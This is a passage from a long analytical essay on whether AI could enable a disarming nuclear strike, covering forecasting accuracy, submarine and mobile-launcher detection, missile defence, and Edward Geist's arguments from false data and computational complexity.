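People closer to the research can also be surprised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

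Experts have underestimated AI at some times and overestimated it at others. The four misses in the table are related. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and forecasters who assumed it would slow down were wrong about nearly everything. Earlier experts expected too much. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon expected machines to make strategic decisions in simplified military operations "in the near-term future", and AI research later went through several slumps when it failed to meet such hopes.

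Surveys of experts have other problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, finds that they may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field, and that changing a question's wording can substantially change the answer. No one has a track record of predicting AGI, either. Progress can also be sudden. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. A skill useful for tracking missiles might appear just as abruptly.

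Forecasters were more accurate about how quickly AI would affect the wider world. Most expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. The forecasting record is a good reason not to rule out very capable AI before 2040, but it doesn't show how soon anyone could turn that AI into a working weapon.

### A capability need only be believed in

Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". This is the workshops' most durable idea because it does not depend on any forecast. A state cannot see how well a rival's system works, and it may lose all its missiles if it wrongly assumes they are safe, so it may take precautions even against a system that doesn't work. It could build more weapons, prepare to launch on warning or, in a severe crisis, fire before it loses the chance. A system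 that nearly works might be even more dangerous than one that fully works, because it could give the attacker only minutes to strike and make both sides feel that they must act at once.

Geist and Lohn's main example is Status-6, a Russian underwater drone. In November 2015 Russian television briefly showed a supposedly secret slide of it, which most Western observers took for a deliberate leak. The slide described a giant torpedo with a nuclear reactor, a very large warhead and a range of up to 10,000 kilometres. A submarine in the Arctic would launch it, and it would steer itself past American defences to the American coast, presumably after an American first strike had destroyed the Kremlin. They see it as a response to Russian fears about American counterforce weapons and missile defences, although these had not removed Russia's ability to retaliate.

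The drone also shows how a weapon that one state sees as insurance can frighten another. At about 100 kilometres an hour, it would take days to cross from the Arctic, so it would be a poor weapon for a surprise attack on missile silos. Western observers nevertheless saw it as a doomsday machine. The drone, which Russia now calls Poseidon, could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, experts still disagree about whether it exists.

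Status-6 only partly supports the argument about AI, because the Russians feared missile defences and accurate weapons, and AI was part of their response. SDI is arguably a closer parallel, since the shield did not exist, but its effect was milder. Moscow spent heavily but did not start a war. The argument also concerns stability more than deterrence, since a frightened state's precautions may leave it better able to retaliate. A belief in AI could end deterrence only if the frightened state gave in without a fight. Geist and Lohn think a feared capability might extract concessions in a crisis but might also provoke an attack, and they cannot tell which is more likely.

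Perceptions can also mislead the owner of an AI system. Some participants could not imagine leaders letting a computer influence decisions about nuclear war, while others could easily picture growing comfortable with it, and the difference seemed to be one of age. An AI adviser would not need access to the weapons to cause a disaster. Lohn and Geist (2018) made the same point to a wider audience in *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?*

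### Hype, trust gaps and calibration

Workshop participants agreed that the riskiest time would come just after AI made something new possible, when errors and misunderstandings were most likely. Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, has since developed a similar idea into a three-stage model. The first stage is hype. In the second, accidents and disappointments create a trust gap, even as the technology improves. In the third, calibration, people have enough experience for their expectations to match what the technology can do.

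There is some evidence for each stage. Linda Skitka and colleagues tested overtrust in an experiment where people monitoring a system did worse with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid than others did without one. They missed events that the aid didn't flag, and followed its advice even when better information contradicted it. In 2003, misplaced confidence in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe contributed to the deaths of allied airmen. Horowitz illustrates a trust gap with Union generals in the American Civil War who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones. But some technologies skip the cycle. Expectations of DVD players, for example, rose roughly in line with what they could do.

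Horowitz expects states' willingness to take risks with AI to depend mainly on how secure they feel. A state that is confident in its second-strike capability has little reason to give nuclear tasks to an unreliable program, whereas one that fears for its weapons may accept the risk. This would help explain why Russia has shown interest in nuclear-armed drones while the United States chose to keep a crew in its new B-21 bomber. It also suggests a possible feedback loop, in which one country's AI makes its rivals feel vulnerable and leads them to adopt riskier AI of their own.

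The model is less reassuring for a disarming strike than for most technologies, because people calibrate their trust in a system by using it. Peacetime practice would help somewhat, since a navy could test a tracking system on its own submarines, and satellites could sometimes confirm where a rival's launchers had been. But nobody could learn how the system performed against a rival that had gone on alert, scattered its forces and brought out decoys it had saved for a war. A president might therefore have to decide whether to trust the system during its hype period or its trust gap, with no good way of knowing which it was in.

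## Checking the arsenal part by part: submarines, mobile launchers and missile defence

A leader who cannot test an AI system can still ask what it would have to do to defeat a nuclear arsenal. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy take this approach in "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", a 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*, and in their 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. They consider how an AI might defeat each part of an arsenal and how the defender could respond. They expect deterrence to survive, but they also expect a costly and dangerous arms race. Their analysis relies on detailed technical studies, and other specialists have reached the opposite conclusion.

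### Listening for submarines

Radar works well against ships and aircraft, but seawater blocks it. Low-frequency sound travels far under water, though the ocean distorts it and shipping adds noise. Ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) are also extremely quiet. In 2009, a British one and a French one collided in the Atlantic. Detection may be getting harder, since *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) reports that warming is shortening the range of underwater acoustic detection in most of the areas studied.

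Tom Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, explains the limits of each sensor used to find submarines in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025). Passive sonar, which only listens, gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance. Active sonar sends out pulses and listens for echoes, but a submarine can usually hear the pulses from much further away than the searcher can detect it. Magnetic detectors pick up a steel hull only at close range. Radar satellites can sometimes see a submarine's wake on the surface, but nobody has shown that they can reliably find one moving slowly at great depth.

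AI might help find submarines through sensor fusion, combining readings from many sensors to reveal traces too faint to notice individually. Winter-Levy describes a system that would merge sonar, magnetic and satellite data with intercepted signals, while underwater drones patrolled the gaps in coverage.

The main obstacle is false alarms. Suppose software classifies a million sounds an hour as submarine or not, and wrongly raises the alarm once in a million classifications. The navy would get 24 false alarms a day in a sea that might contain five submarines. If it made the software less sensitive, it would miss real submarines. Tracking programs can also join several false alarms into the path of a submarine that isn't there. Stefanick notes that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking program can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. The threshold differs between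 systems, but it means a better program cannot always make up for poor data. The defender can make the data worse, for instance by playing a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

Stefanick also estimates how long a search would take, on assumptions that favour the hunter. The estimate assumes that five Russian or Chinese missile submarines each patrol a known area of 600,000 square kilometres. Two American attack submarines search each area at 10 kilometres an hour, detect everything within 10 kilometres, never raise a false alarm and meet no resistance. Each pair would cover its area in about 63 days. But a moving submarine can wander into water that the hunters have already searched, so the chance that they have found it after *t* days is roughly 1 − e^(−t/63). This reaches 95 per cent only after about 180 days. The chance that all five have been found is about 10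 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent (0.95 to the fifth power) after 180.

By the same formula, an AI would have to extend the detection range to nearly 50 kilometres to give a 95 per cent chance of finding all five submarines within 60 days, and to about 400 kilometres to do it within a week. Software that doubled the range would be a major achievement, but the search would still take months. American submarines patrol areas about ten times as large, so finding them would take about ten times as long.

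A navy could follow each missile submarine from port instead of searching for it at sea. This would occupy much of the American attack fleet, which shrank from 96 submarines in 1985 to 50 in 2022 and would be needed for other missions in a war. China and Russia also keep their missile submarines in "bastions", defended seas close to home, where a submarine can lead its pursuer over sensors on the seabed. AI may help the defender more than the pursuer here, because the defender can train it on years of recordings from its own waters and knows which vessels were there.

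Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) reviewed the technologies that worry other analysts and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and only gradually. *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, a summary of the research, explains that quantum sensors don't address the problems that limit detection today, while lasers and satellites would need implausibly large advances. Sanchez based the assessment of AI on unclassified research, so a navy with better secret software could be further ahead.

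### A forecast of transparent oceans

*Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020), by researchers from the Australian National University and elsewhere, reached a very different conclusion. It estimated an 80 per cent chance that the oceans would be transparent in the 2050s, meaning that sensors could detect submarines and other large objects underwater.

They did not calculate search times. At a two-day workshop in May 2019 they chose ten factors, including batteries, underwater communication, new sensors and ways of hiding submarines. They gave each factor an initial 50 per cent chance of developing far enough to matter, then judged how strongly the factors would affect one another. Fields that had advanced rapidly for decades generally got 90 per cent, and fields that had advanced steadily got 75 per cent. They added evidence from 16 publications, and a program called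 Intelfuze, made for intelligence analysts, combined the judgements. They also ran the model without some of its factors:

| Assumptions | Chance that the oceans become transparent by the 2050s |
| --- | --- |
| All factors included | 80% |
| Favourable geography gives the searcher no help | 71% |
| No progress in hiding submarines | 88% |
| Neither | 83% |

*Progress in detection tech could render submarines useless by the 2050s*, the researchers' later article for The Conversation, gives the result as 75 or 90 per cent, depending on perspective. The researchers had used these round values for "likely" and "very likely".

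The results depend heavily on the researchers' inputs. They drew 26 observations about progress in detection from the literature and rated 23 of them as making success 90 per cent likely. One of the 23 came from a study that used traces of DNA in seawater to find sharks. The researchers counted it as evidence that new sensors would detect the next generation of stealthy submarines. One think-tank report supplied evidence on eight of the ten factors. Only one factor, progress in hiding submarines, could count against transparency, and none dealt with false alarms. The 80 per cent figure mostly reflects the group's optimism about sensors, so it is weak evidence against Stefanick's physics.

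Both could still be right, because Stefanick looks about 20 years ahead and the Australian forecast is for the 2050s. Others expect the oceans to become transparent much sooner. An article from City St George's, a London university, suggests that by the 2030s networks of sensors and AI may expose submarines as radar exposed aircraft. Asia Times reports claims in Chinese articles that such a system could cut the survivability of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, say building one would take several layers of connected sensors and presumably a great deal of data on how the target submarines sound. A navy could hardly install such a network in a rival's home waters unnoticed.

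### Following launchers on the road

Satellites can photograph a mobile launcher, so it is easier to spot than a submarine, but it is hard to track. The attacker has to distinguish it from other heavy vehicles, then look again often enough to know that a later sighting is of the same launcher. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour can be up to 10 kilometres away after ten minutes and 60 kilometres away after an hour, which makes the search area up to 36 times larger. Roads and terrain limit where it can go, which reduces the area to search.

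Winter-Levy thinks AI is fairly well suited to finding mobile launchers. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training AI to recognize them. Better software could greatly reduce the area that an attacker would have to bombard.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017) that better sensors and more accurate weapons were making nuclear forces much easier to find and destroy. They used North Korea as their example for mobile launchers. MacDonald's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* modelled how several kinds of sensors could work together and reached a more reassuring conclusion. MacDonald concludes that states can keep their launchers safe today with simple changes in how they operate them, and that technical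 countermeasures, some already in use, could keep them safe into the near future.

MacDonald's model includes radar satellites, which work through cloud and darkness. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* explains that one of their three modes has a narrow field of view and another detects only moving targets, so a driver who knows when a satellite will pass overhead can evade that mode by parking. Tracking launchers this way would require 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. The defender can respond much more cheaply by hanging netting over roads or building decoys. In a crisis it could also shoot at the satellites, though Lalwani notes that this would be provocative.

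Some of the disagreement arises because analysts are considering different countries' mobile launchers. North Korea has roughly an eightieth of China's area, so a method of finding launchers that works there might fail against China or Russia. But an attacker with enough warheads doesn't need perfect tracking. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a planned American radar system could follow China's DF-31 missiles continuously, but warned that they might still not survive an attack because the American arsenal was so large.

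By a rough calculation, AI could matter most in telling mobile launchers from decoys. Geist and Lohn used a RAND estimate of three 475-kiloton warheads per launcher. At that rate, destroying China's 132 mobile launchers would take about 400 warheads. The United States has 1,770 warheads of all kinds deployed. If China fielded three convincing decoys for every launcher, the attack would take nearly 1,600. An AI that could identify the decoys would cut the number back to about 400, so the outcome depends a good deal on how convincing the decoys are.

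Paul Bracken of Yale University is less confident that defenders will stay ahead. His *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, argues that Americans have systematically underestimated how fast military technology changes. The warning is fair, but it applies to those hiding missiles as well as those hunting them. Bracken's examples include North Korea's missile programme and the shrinking of warheads to fit mobile missiles, which gave the hunters more missiles to find.

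### Shooting down what is left

If a few weapons escape, the attacker might hope to intercept them, but missiles cross space at about 20 times the speed of sound. Lalwani expects American defences to stop a lone intercontinental missile, but their success rate would fall sharply against a large salvo. Decoys make interception harder still, because an extra decoy often costs much less than an extra interceptor.

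AI could predict trajectories, speed up decisions and help engineers design lighter interceptors. It might also learn to tell warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable examples, and rivals have strong reasons to hide theirs. Winter-Levy adds that rivals could stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the training data. Parnas made much the same objection to SDI's software in 1985, and it still applies to machine learning.

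Winter-Levy recommends the physicist Laura Grego's work on the wider contest between missile defences and countermeasures. In Winter-Levy's view, most experts think this contest strongly favours the side firing the missiles. That side can launch from unexpected directions, use hypersonic missiles that manoeuvre in flight, or attack the defences first. It could also avoid the defences altogether by smuggling a nuclear device into the target country, much as Ukraine smuggled weapons into Russia to attack its airfields.

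In May 2025 President Trump announced Golden Dome, a plan for a national missile shield, at a price of $175 billion. Winter-Levy puts the possible cost at around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. The second figure is twenty times the first, probably because the two are for very different shields. As of late 2026, the United States has no defence that could stop a large Russian or Chinese attack, and rivals would have years to watch it build one.

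### How close to perfect is close enough

The audit is persuasive largely because the attacker would have to find everything at once. Suppose an AI has a 99 per cent chance of finding each of a rival's 100 mobile launchers. If the errors are independent, so that missing one launcher doesn't make it more likely to miss another, the chance of finding them all is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or 37 per cent. If the rival also has ten submarines and the AI has a 95 per cent chance of finding each, the chance of finding everything falls to 22 per cent. At the same detection rates, the chance for China's 132 mobile launchers and six submarines would be about 20 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of finding all 100 launchers, the AI would need a chance of no more than about one in 10,000 of missing each one.

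But errors are unlikely to be independent. Launchers of the same type use the same camouflage, so a trick that hides one will probably hide others. In each row of this table the AI finds 99 per cent of the 100 launchers on average:

| How the errors arise | Chance of finding all 100 | Chance of missing five or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 37% | 0.3% |
| Partly from one trick, which the rival has a 10% chance of possessing | 81% | 10% |
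| All together: the AI finds every launcher or none | 99% | 1% |

In the middle row, the AI has a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each launcher if the rival has no trick, and about a 91 per cent chance if the rival has one.

Linked errors make complete success much more likely, but also make a bad failure more likely. An analyst therefore cannot conclude from a detection rate of 99 per cent that a disarming strike would probably fail. However, the attacker needs to know the chance that the rival is holding back a countermeasure, and peacetime tests cannot measure that. Lalwani similarly argues that a state can be certain it knows where all the weapons are only if it is certain it has seen through every countermeasure.

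Checking each part of an arsenal separately can also make the whole look safer than it is. A missile defence that stops 80 per cent of single missiles would be nearly useless against a full Russian attack, but adding it to the independent case, with 100 launchers and ten submarines, raises the attacker's chance of escaping all retaliation from 22 to 49 per cent. This assumes that each surviving launcher fires one missile with one warhead and that any surviving submarine gets through. Most of the remaining risk comes from the submarines.

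The number of hidden weapons also varies from day to day. Satellites can see submarines in port, and in Stefanick's example only about half of Russia's submarines are at sea. An attacker who struck by surprise in quiet times would therefore have fewer targets to find than the audit implies. In a crisis, when a leader would be most tempted to strike, more of the weapons would be hidden.

### Methods that nobody has thought of

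An audit can cover only the methods that somebody has named. Winter-Levy accepts that AI might invent others, and that these are very hard to reason about in advance. Partly to address this problem, Bradbury and colleagues rated broad fields of science instead of particular devices, pointing out that nobody had anticipated the impact of lasers or the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Their approach can allow for unforeseen discoveries, but it lacks the measurements that let a reader check Stefanick's estimate. Neither approach gives a trustworthy probability for an unknown discovery.

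Winter-Levy answers that even very powerful AI would have to obey the laws of physics. This is a good reply to someone who imagines a new sensor that sees through the ocean, but it is weaker against methods that avoid the ocean, such as hacking into the systems a navy uses to follow and communicate with its own submarines. Winter-Levy and Lalwani regard cyberattacks, including those on command systems, as the most uncertain part of their audit. Winter-Levy also mentions Edward Geist's argument that some of these problems may be computationally intractable for any AI, but hesitates to go that far.

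Unknown discoveries could equally help the defender, so they are a reason for wider uncertainty and do not obviously favour the attacker. Stefanick cites two RAND researchers' suggestion that military deception will be AI's "killer app", but expects AI to improve existing decoys more than revolutionise them.

### Windows of vulnerability

The audit also assumes that defenders adapt in time, but sometimes they have been slow to do so. During the Cold War, Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later told interviewers that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". He felt able to do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice. This advantage fell short of a disarming capability, but the Soviet Union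 had left its submarines exposed for years despite having strong reasons to protect them.

If an attacker needs one year to turn a breakthrough into a workable plan, and the defender needs three to notice and respond, the defender is vulnerable for two years.

Some people expect a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that this could change their conclusion, but argue that armed forces would still need time to test a new system, revise their plans and prepare an attack that allows no mistakes. Leaders would also have to be willing to rely on the system when launching hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. But the defender's bureaucracy would also take time to respond, so these delays prevent a period of vulnerability only if they slow the attacker at least as much as the defender.

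The defender has one advantage in this race, since many countermeasures are simple. A state doesn't need advanced AI of its own to put netting over roads, build decoys or make its launchers drive faster. Winter-Levy therefore thinks a major nuclear power would fall badly behind only if things went wrong.

Software improvements are the hardest case for the authors' argument because a rival may not notice them. Winter-Levy accepts that this could open a larger window. Better software might also extract new information from old data. If the United States has stored years of images of Chinese launchers, a new program could find patterns in how the launchers move, and China could not hide what the satellites had already recorded.

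A rival's secrecy matters less when a state can adopt countermeasures without knowing what the rival has achieved. China could vary its launchers' routes and build decoys as a routine precaution, and a navy can check for pursuers every time a missile submarine leaves port. An improved program would still have to work with its sensor data, including the false alarms. Hidden progress is therefore more dangerous for launchers that follow regular habits under clear skies than for submarines that few sensors ever detect.

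Winter-Levy and Lalwani do not find their own conclusion comforting, because constant precautions have drawbacks. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and more warheads and decoys cost money and make the rival more suspicious. Winter-Levy and Lalwani advise governments to bring AI experts into nuclear planning, search nuclear systems for weaknesses that an advanced AI could exploit, and keep talking to their rivals. They also want officials to be careful about describing AI as a race for a wonder weapon.

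## Edward Geist's argument from computer science

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's audit leaves open the possibility that AI will invent a method of attack nobody has thought of. Edward Geist, co-author of RAND's 2018 workshop report, tries to rule this out in the book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). He argues that a disarming strike requires some things no computer can do, however intelligent its software. If he is right, analysts don't have to guess what a superintelligence might invent.

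In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Geist argues against an old hope that computers will show commanders everything on the battlefield. Insight Turkey's review of the book traces the hope to SAGE, an American air-defence network of the 1950s. In 1996 the chief of staff of the US Air Force predicted that early in the 21st century it would be possible to find, track and "target anything that moves on the surface of the earth". More recently, Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms-control negotiator, has warned that sensors combined with data analysis may expose mobile missiles and submarines.

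Herbert Lin of Stanford University explains Geist's reasoning in *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), a review for the Arms Control Association. Geist thinks theoretical computer science explains why new military computers have repeatedly failed to meet expectations. The failures alone would not show this, because early versions of most technologies disappoint. Geist's case depends on two separate arguments, one about false data and one about the amount of computation.

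### Deciding what to disbelieve

Suppose an attacker wants to know which of three sites, A, B and C, hold missile launchers. Each site either holds one or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. The attacker has four reports:

- At least one of the sites holds a launcher.
- A holds a launcher only if B does.
- B and C never hold launchers at the same time.
- C holds a launcher only if A does.

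Two arrangements fit all four reports, either a launcher at B alone or launchers at both A and B. Another report might show which is right. But if the rival may have planted one of the four, seven of the eight arrangements are possible again, and a faster computer can't reduce that number.

To do better, the attacker needs a theory of which reports to trust, and Lin points out that this theory has to come from outside the reports. Any further data the attacker collects to support the theory may also be false. A spy may be working for the other side, a sensor may be faulty, and there may be dangers that nobody has thought to check for. In an interview published by KBIA, a Missouri radio station, Geist said that a bigger computer can't make up for missing knowledge.

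Knowledge is still possible, since intelligence agencies routinely work with unreliable sources and become more confident when independent ones agree. But they have to judge whether their sources really are independent, and a rival that controls several of them can make those sources agree. Geist's argument therefore shows that an attacker cannot get certainty from processing alone. This matters more for a disarming strike than for most military operations, because a disarming strike needs near-certainty.

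### How the work grows

Even if every report is true, working out what the reports imply together may take too long. Each extra site doubles the number of possible arrangements. With 100 sites there are about 10^30 arrangements, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more sites in the same time.

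Methods better than checking every arrangement could handle 100 sites easily. But even with the best methods known before October 2026, the worst-case time, meaning the longest a method might need, doubled with every two or three sites added. A problem is intractable if the worst-case time of every possible method grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives another example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose someone at Facebook wants to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group quickly, since it contains only 44,850 pairs. Finding such a group is much harder, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups.

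Problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly belong to a class called NP, and those it can also solve quickly belong to a class called P. The hardest problems in NP, called NP-complete, include the friends problem and the general version of the launcher problem. A fast way to solve any one of them would give a fast way to solve them all. Most experts believe that no such method exists, and therefore that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

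Geist told KBIA that AI researchers have found reasoning under uncertainty to be computationally intractable. This general statement covers a family of results, which differ in what they assume:

| Task | Difficulty in the worst case | Unproved assumption needed to call it intractable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding an arrangement that fits a set of reports | NP-complete | P and NP are different |
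| One planner choosing a limited number of actions with partial information | PSPACE-complete, at least as hard as anything in NP | P and PSPACE are different |
| Several hunters who must plan together but cannot pool what each of them sees | NEXP-complete | None |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though possibly in an enormous amount of time. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, Brice, Cano and colleagues (2026) showed that the single planner's problem stays in this class even if an adversary chooses the starting position. NEXP contains still harder problems, and mathematicians have proved that no fast general method exists for the hardest of them. But hunters with good communications could pool their information and face the single planner's problem instead.

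Lin reports that Geist compares the computer's task to a nightmarish bureaucracy. An official cannot sign one form until the applicant has completed another, which requires a third, and the process might take centuries even if the clerks worked without breaks. Adding sensors may make the task harder, because the computer has to reconcile each new reading with all the others.

Whether extra data add to the burden depends on what they are about. A fifth report about sites A, B and C could rule out arrangements without adding any. A report about a new site adds an unknown and doubles the number of arrangements, and so does a report that may or may not be true. Geist's claim about the burden of extra data is therefore strongest when the data are unreliable.

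### Easier cases and good-enough answers

Lin admires the book but raises two objections to the argument from complexity. One is that a problem can be intractable in the worst case but easy in most cases that arise in practice. Engineers routinely use programs called SAT solvers on problems that resemble the launcher example and have many thousands of unknowns. Fortnow believes that P and NP are different but points out that SAT solvers and neural networks could still "work just fine on the problems we actually care about".

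Lin asks whether the designer of a military system could promise that its commander would never face a worst case. That promise would be risky against an enemy who chooses what the system sees. But to make the attacker's computation hard, a rival would have to know roughly how the attacker's software worked, then arrange real vehicles to defeat it. A rival can usually protect itself much more simply by withholding information, for example by parking its launchers in tunnels.

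The other objection is that an approximate answer may be good enough. For some intractable problems, a fast method can guarantee a solution at least half as good as the best one. If the best possible search would find all of China's 132 mobile launchers, such a method would be guaranteed to find at least 66. That might be very helpful to an army in a conventional war, but it would be useless to a state that hoped to escape nuclear retaliation.

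Approximate methods often do much better than their guarantees, though, and some errors don't matter. A nuclear weapon can destroy a launcher anywhere within its blast area, so an attacker can work with approximate positions, but it still needs a complete list of launchers.

*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes further than Lin and argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI can do, because its results mainly concern fully general methods. That is too strong, since modern encryption depends on problems that seem to be hard in ordinary cases as well as the worst ones. But nobody has shown that finding a few hundred launchers and submarines is that kind of problem. Winter-Levy seems right to be reluctant to go as far as Geist, because the complexity results rule out a method guaranteed to work quickly in every case, and an attacker needs only one that works in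 the case at hand.

### Fog-of-war machines

Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. A "fog-of-war machine" is a system that uses AI to deceive an enemy's sensors and analysts. Its possible components, according to Insight Turkey, include fake images, forged radio traffic, false radar signals, and physical objects designed to make an AI misclassify them. The machine could also give analysts more information than they can examine.

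Geist names the strategy "Anti-WOPR" after WOPR, the military computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*. A state following this strategy would try to prevent its rival from having an all-seeing computer, and would not need one of its own. It could do this by creating situations with several reasonable interpretations, none of which the rival could quickly confirm or reject. Geist calls this "engineered multistability".

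Geist expects deception to gain more than detection, mainly because both use the same tools. A navy can test its own submarines against a program that finds submarines in noisy data, changing how they behave until the program fails to find them. Lin adds that the defender knows its own forces and can try many countermeasures in simulation, while the attacker has to plan without knowing which ones it will meet. Air forces responded similarly when radar exposed their bombers, using jamming, strips of reflective material called chaff, and low flying.

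No theorem supports this forecast. A defender can test its submarines only against the detection software it has, and the attacker's may be better. The defender's knowledge of its own forces is a more dependable advantage, because it does not require having the better AI.

One of the book's appendices analyses camouflage with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. To update the odds that a claim is true, the rule multiplies them by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

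In an invented example, a region contains 100 launchers and 9,900 ordinary trucks, so the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 99. A sensor flags 95 per cent of launchers and 1 per cent of trucks. The ratio is 95, so the odds for a flagged vehicle are 95 to 99, or a chance of about 49 per cent. The defender can lower this chance in two ways:

| What the defender does | Launchers flagged | Trucks flagged | Chance that a flagged vehicle is a launcher |
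| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| Camouflages the launchers so that the sensor flags only half of them | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| Makes 500 trucks look like launchers | 95 | 569 | 14% |

Camouflage leaves 50 launchers that the attacker doesn't know about, which is enough to ruin a disarming strike. Disguising trucks leaves only five such launchers, but the attacker has to destroy 664 vehicles instead of 194. Disguise therefore works best against an attacker that is short of weapons.

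Suppose the attacker adds a second sensor that is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors. If the disguise doesn't fool the new sensor, a vehicle that both sensors flag has a 94 per cent chance of being a launcher. If the disguise fools both, the chance is only 17 per cent, so combining sensors does little against a disguise that fools them all.

The attacker also needs to know which kind of disguise it is facing. If the disguise fools both sensors, they will together flag about 542 vehicles, the same number they would flag if the rival had 600 real launchers and no disguised trucks. The attacker cannot tell these two situations apart from the readings. It would have to learn from another source how many launchers the rival had built, and the rival may have falsified that information too.

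Deception can also help an attacker. Geist told KBIA that some nuclear wars are "potentially winnable", but only against an adversary who lets the attacker win. The example was a president who mistakes a real attack for a false alarm and doesn't retaliate until it is too late. A fog-of-war machine might encourage that mistake, although submarine crews could still retaliate later if they survived and had orders to.

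The interviewer also asked whether an outsider could trick the United States and Russia into attacking each other. Geist thought this would be difficult for now because of how governments confirm that an attack is under way. AI deception may make hidden weapons safer and warning systems less trustworthy, which could protect deterrence but somewhat reduce stability.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

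In October 2026 AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption about computational difficulty. OpenAI announced its model's computer-checked proof on 26 October, and Anthropic then released its own refutation. Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also on Computational Complexity.

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the general version of the launcher problem. Each report mentions at most three yes-or-no unknowns, and the computer must decide whether all the reports can be true together. The hypothesis is that for some fixed positive number *c*, every method takes at least about 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of unknowns. A stronger version is that when each report may mention more unknowns, no method can do much better than checking every arrangement.

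Both claims are false. OpenAI's method takes roughly 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*) steps, where the O stands for a constant multiple. As *n* grows, log log *n* divided by √log *n* slowly approaches zero, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed positive *c*. The number of steps still grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, so the method does not show that 3-SAT is in P.

The refutation changes the argument from complexity, because no one can now defend Geist by saying that reconciling yes-or-no reports must take exponential time. Researchers had also used the hypothesis to show that many other problems were hard, including finding large groups of mutual friends. Those results have lost their support, but Fortnow notes that they may still be true.

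Most of the argument still holds, because "intractable" is a weaker claim than "exponential". NP-complete problems are still intractable if P and NP are different, which is an open question. The method also doesn't extend to NP problems in general. It doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many unknowns. The result for hunters who cannot pool their information does not depend on the hypothesis.

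The new method has no practical use for targeting. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien calculates from OpenAI's own settings that the method checks every arrangement unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such an input. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the method will ever beat the SAT solvers that engineers already use.

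The refutation is also a reason to be cautious about predicting what AI cannot do. In 2022 Fortnow thought AI was far from being able to fill in the details of a research paper's proofs. Less than five years later, it was finding the proofs itself. Fortnow has given up predicting what AI will prove next, though he still expects the P versus NP question to need techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. An argument that no machine will ever do something can fail if its assumptions are false, and much of complexity theory rests on unproved assumptions.

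The argument from false data does not depend on any of them. In his remark to KBIA about bigger computers, Geist conflated the two arguments by presenting missing knowledge as a consequence of intractability. But the knowledge would still be missing if the computation were easy. Even if someone proved that P equals NP and found a fast method for every problem in NP, an attacker could not tell from the readings on those 542 flagged vehicles whether the rival had 600 launchers or 100.

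## "Superintelligence Strategy" and its game theory (2025)

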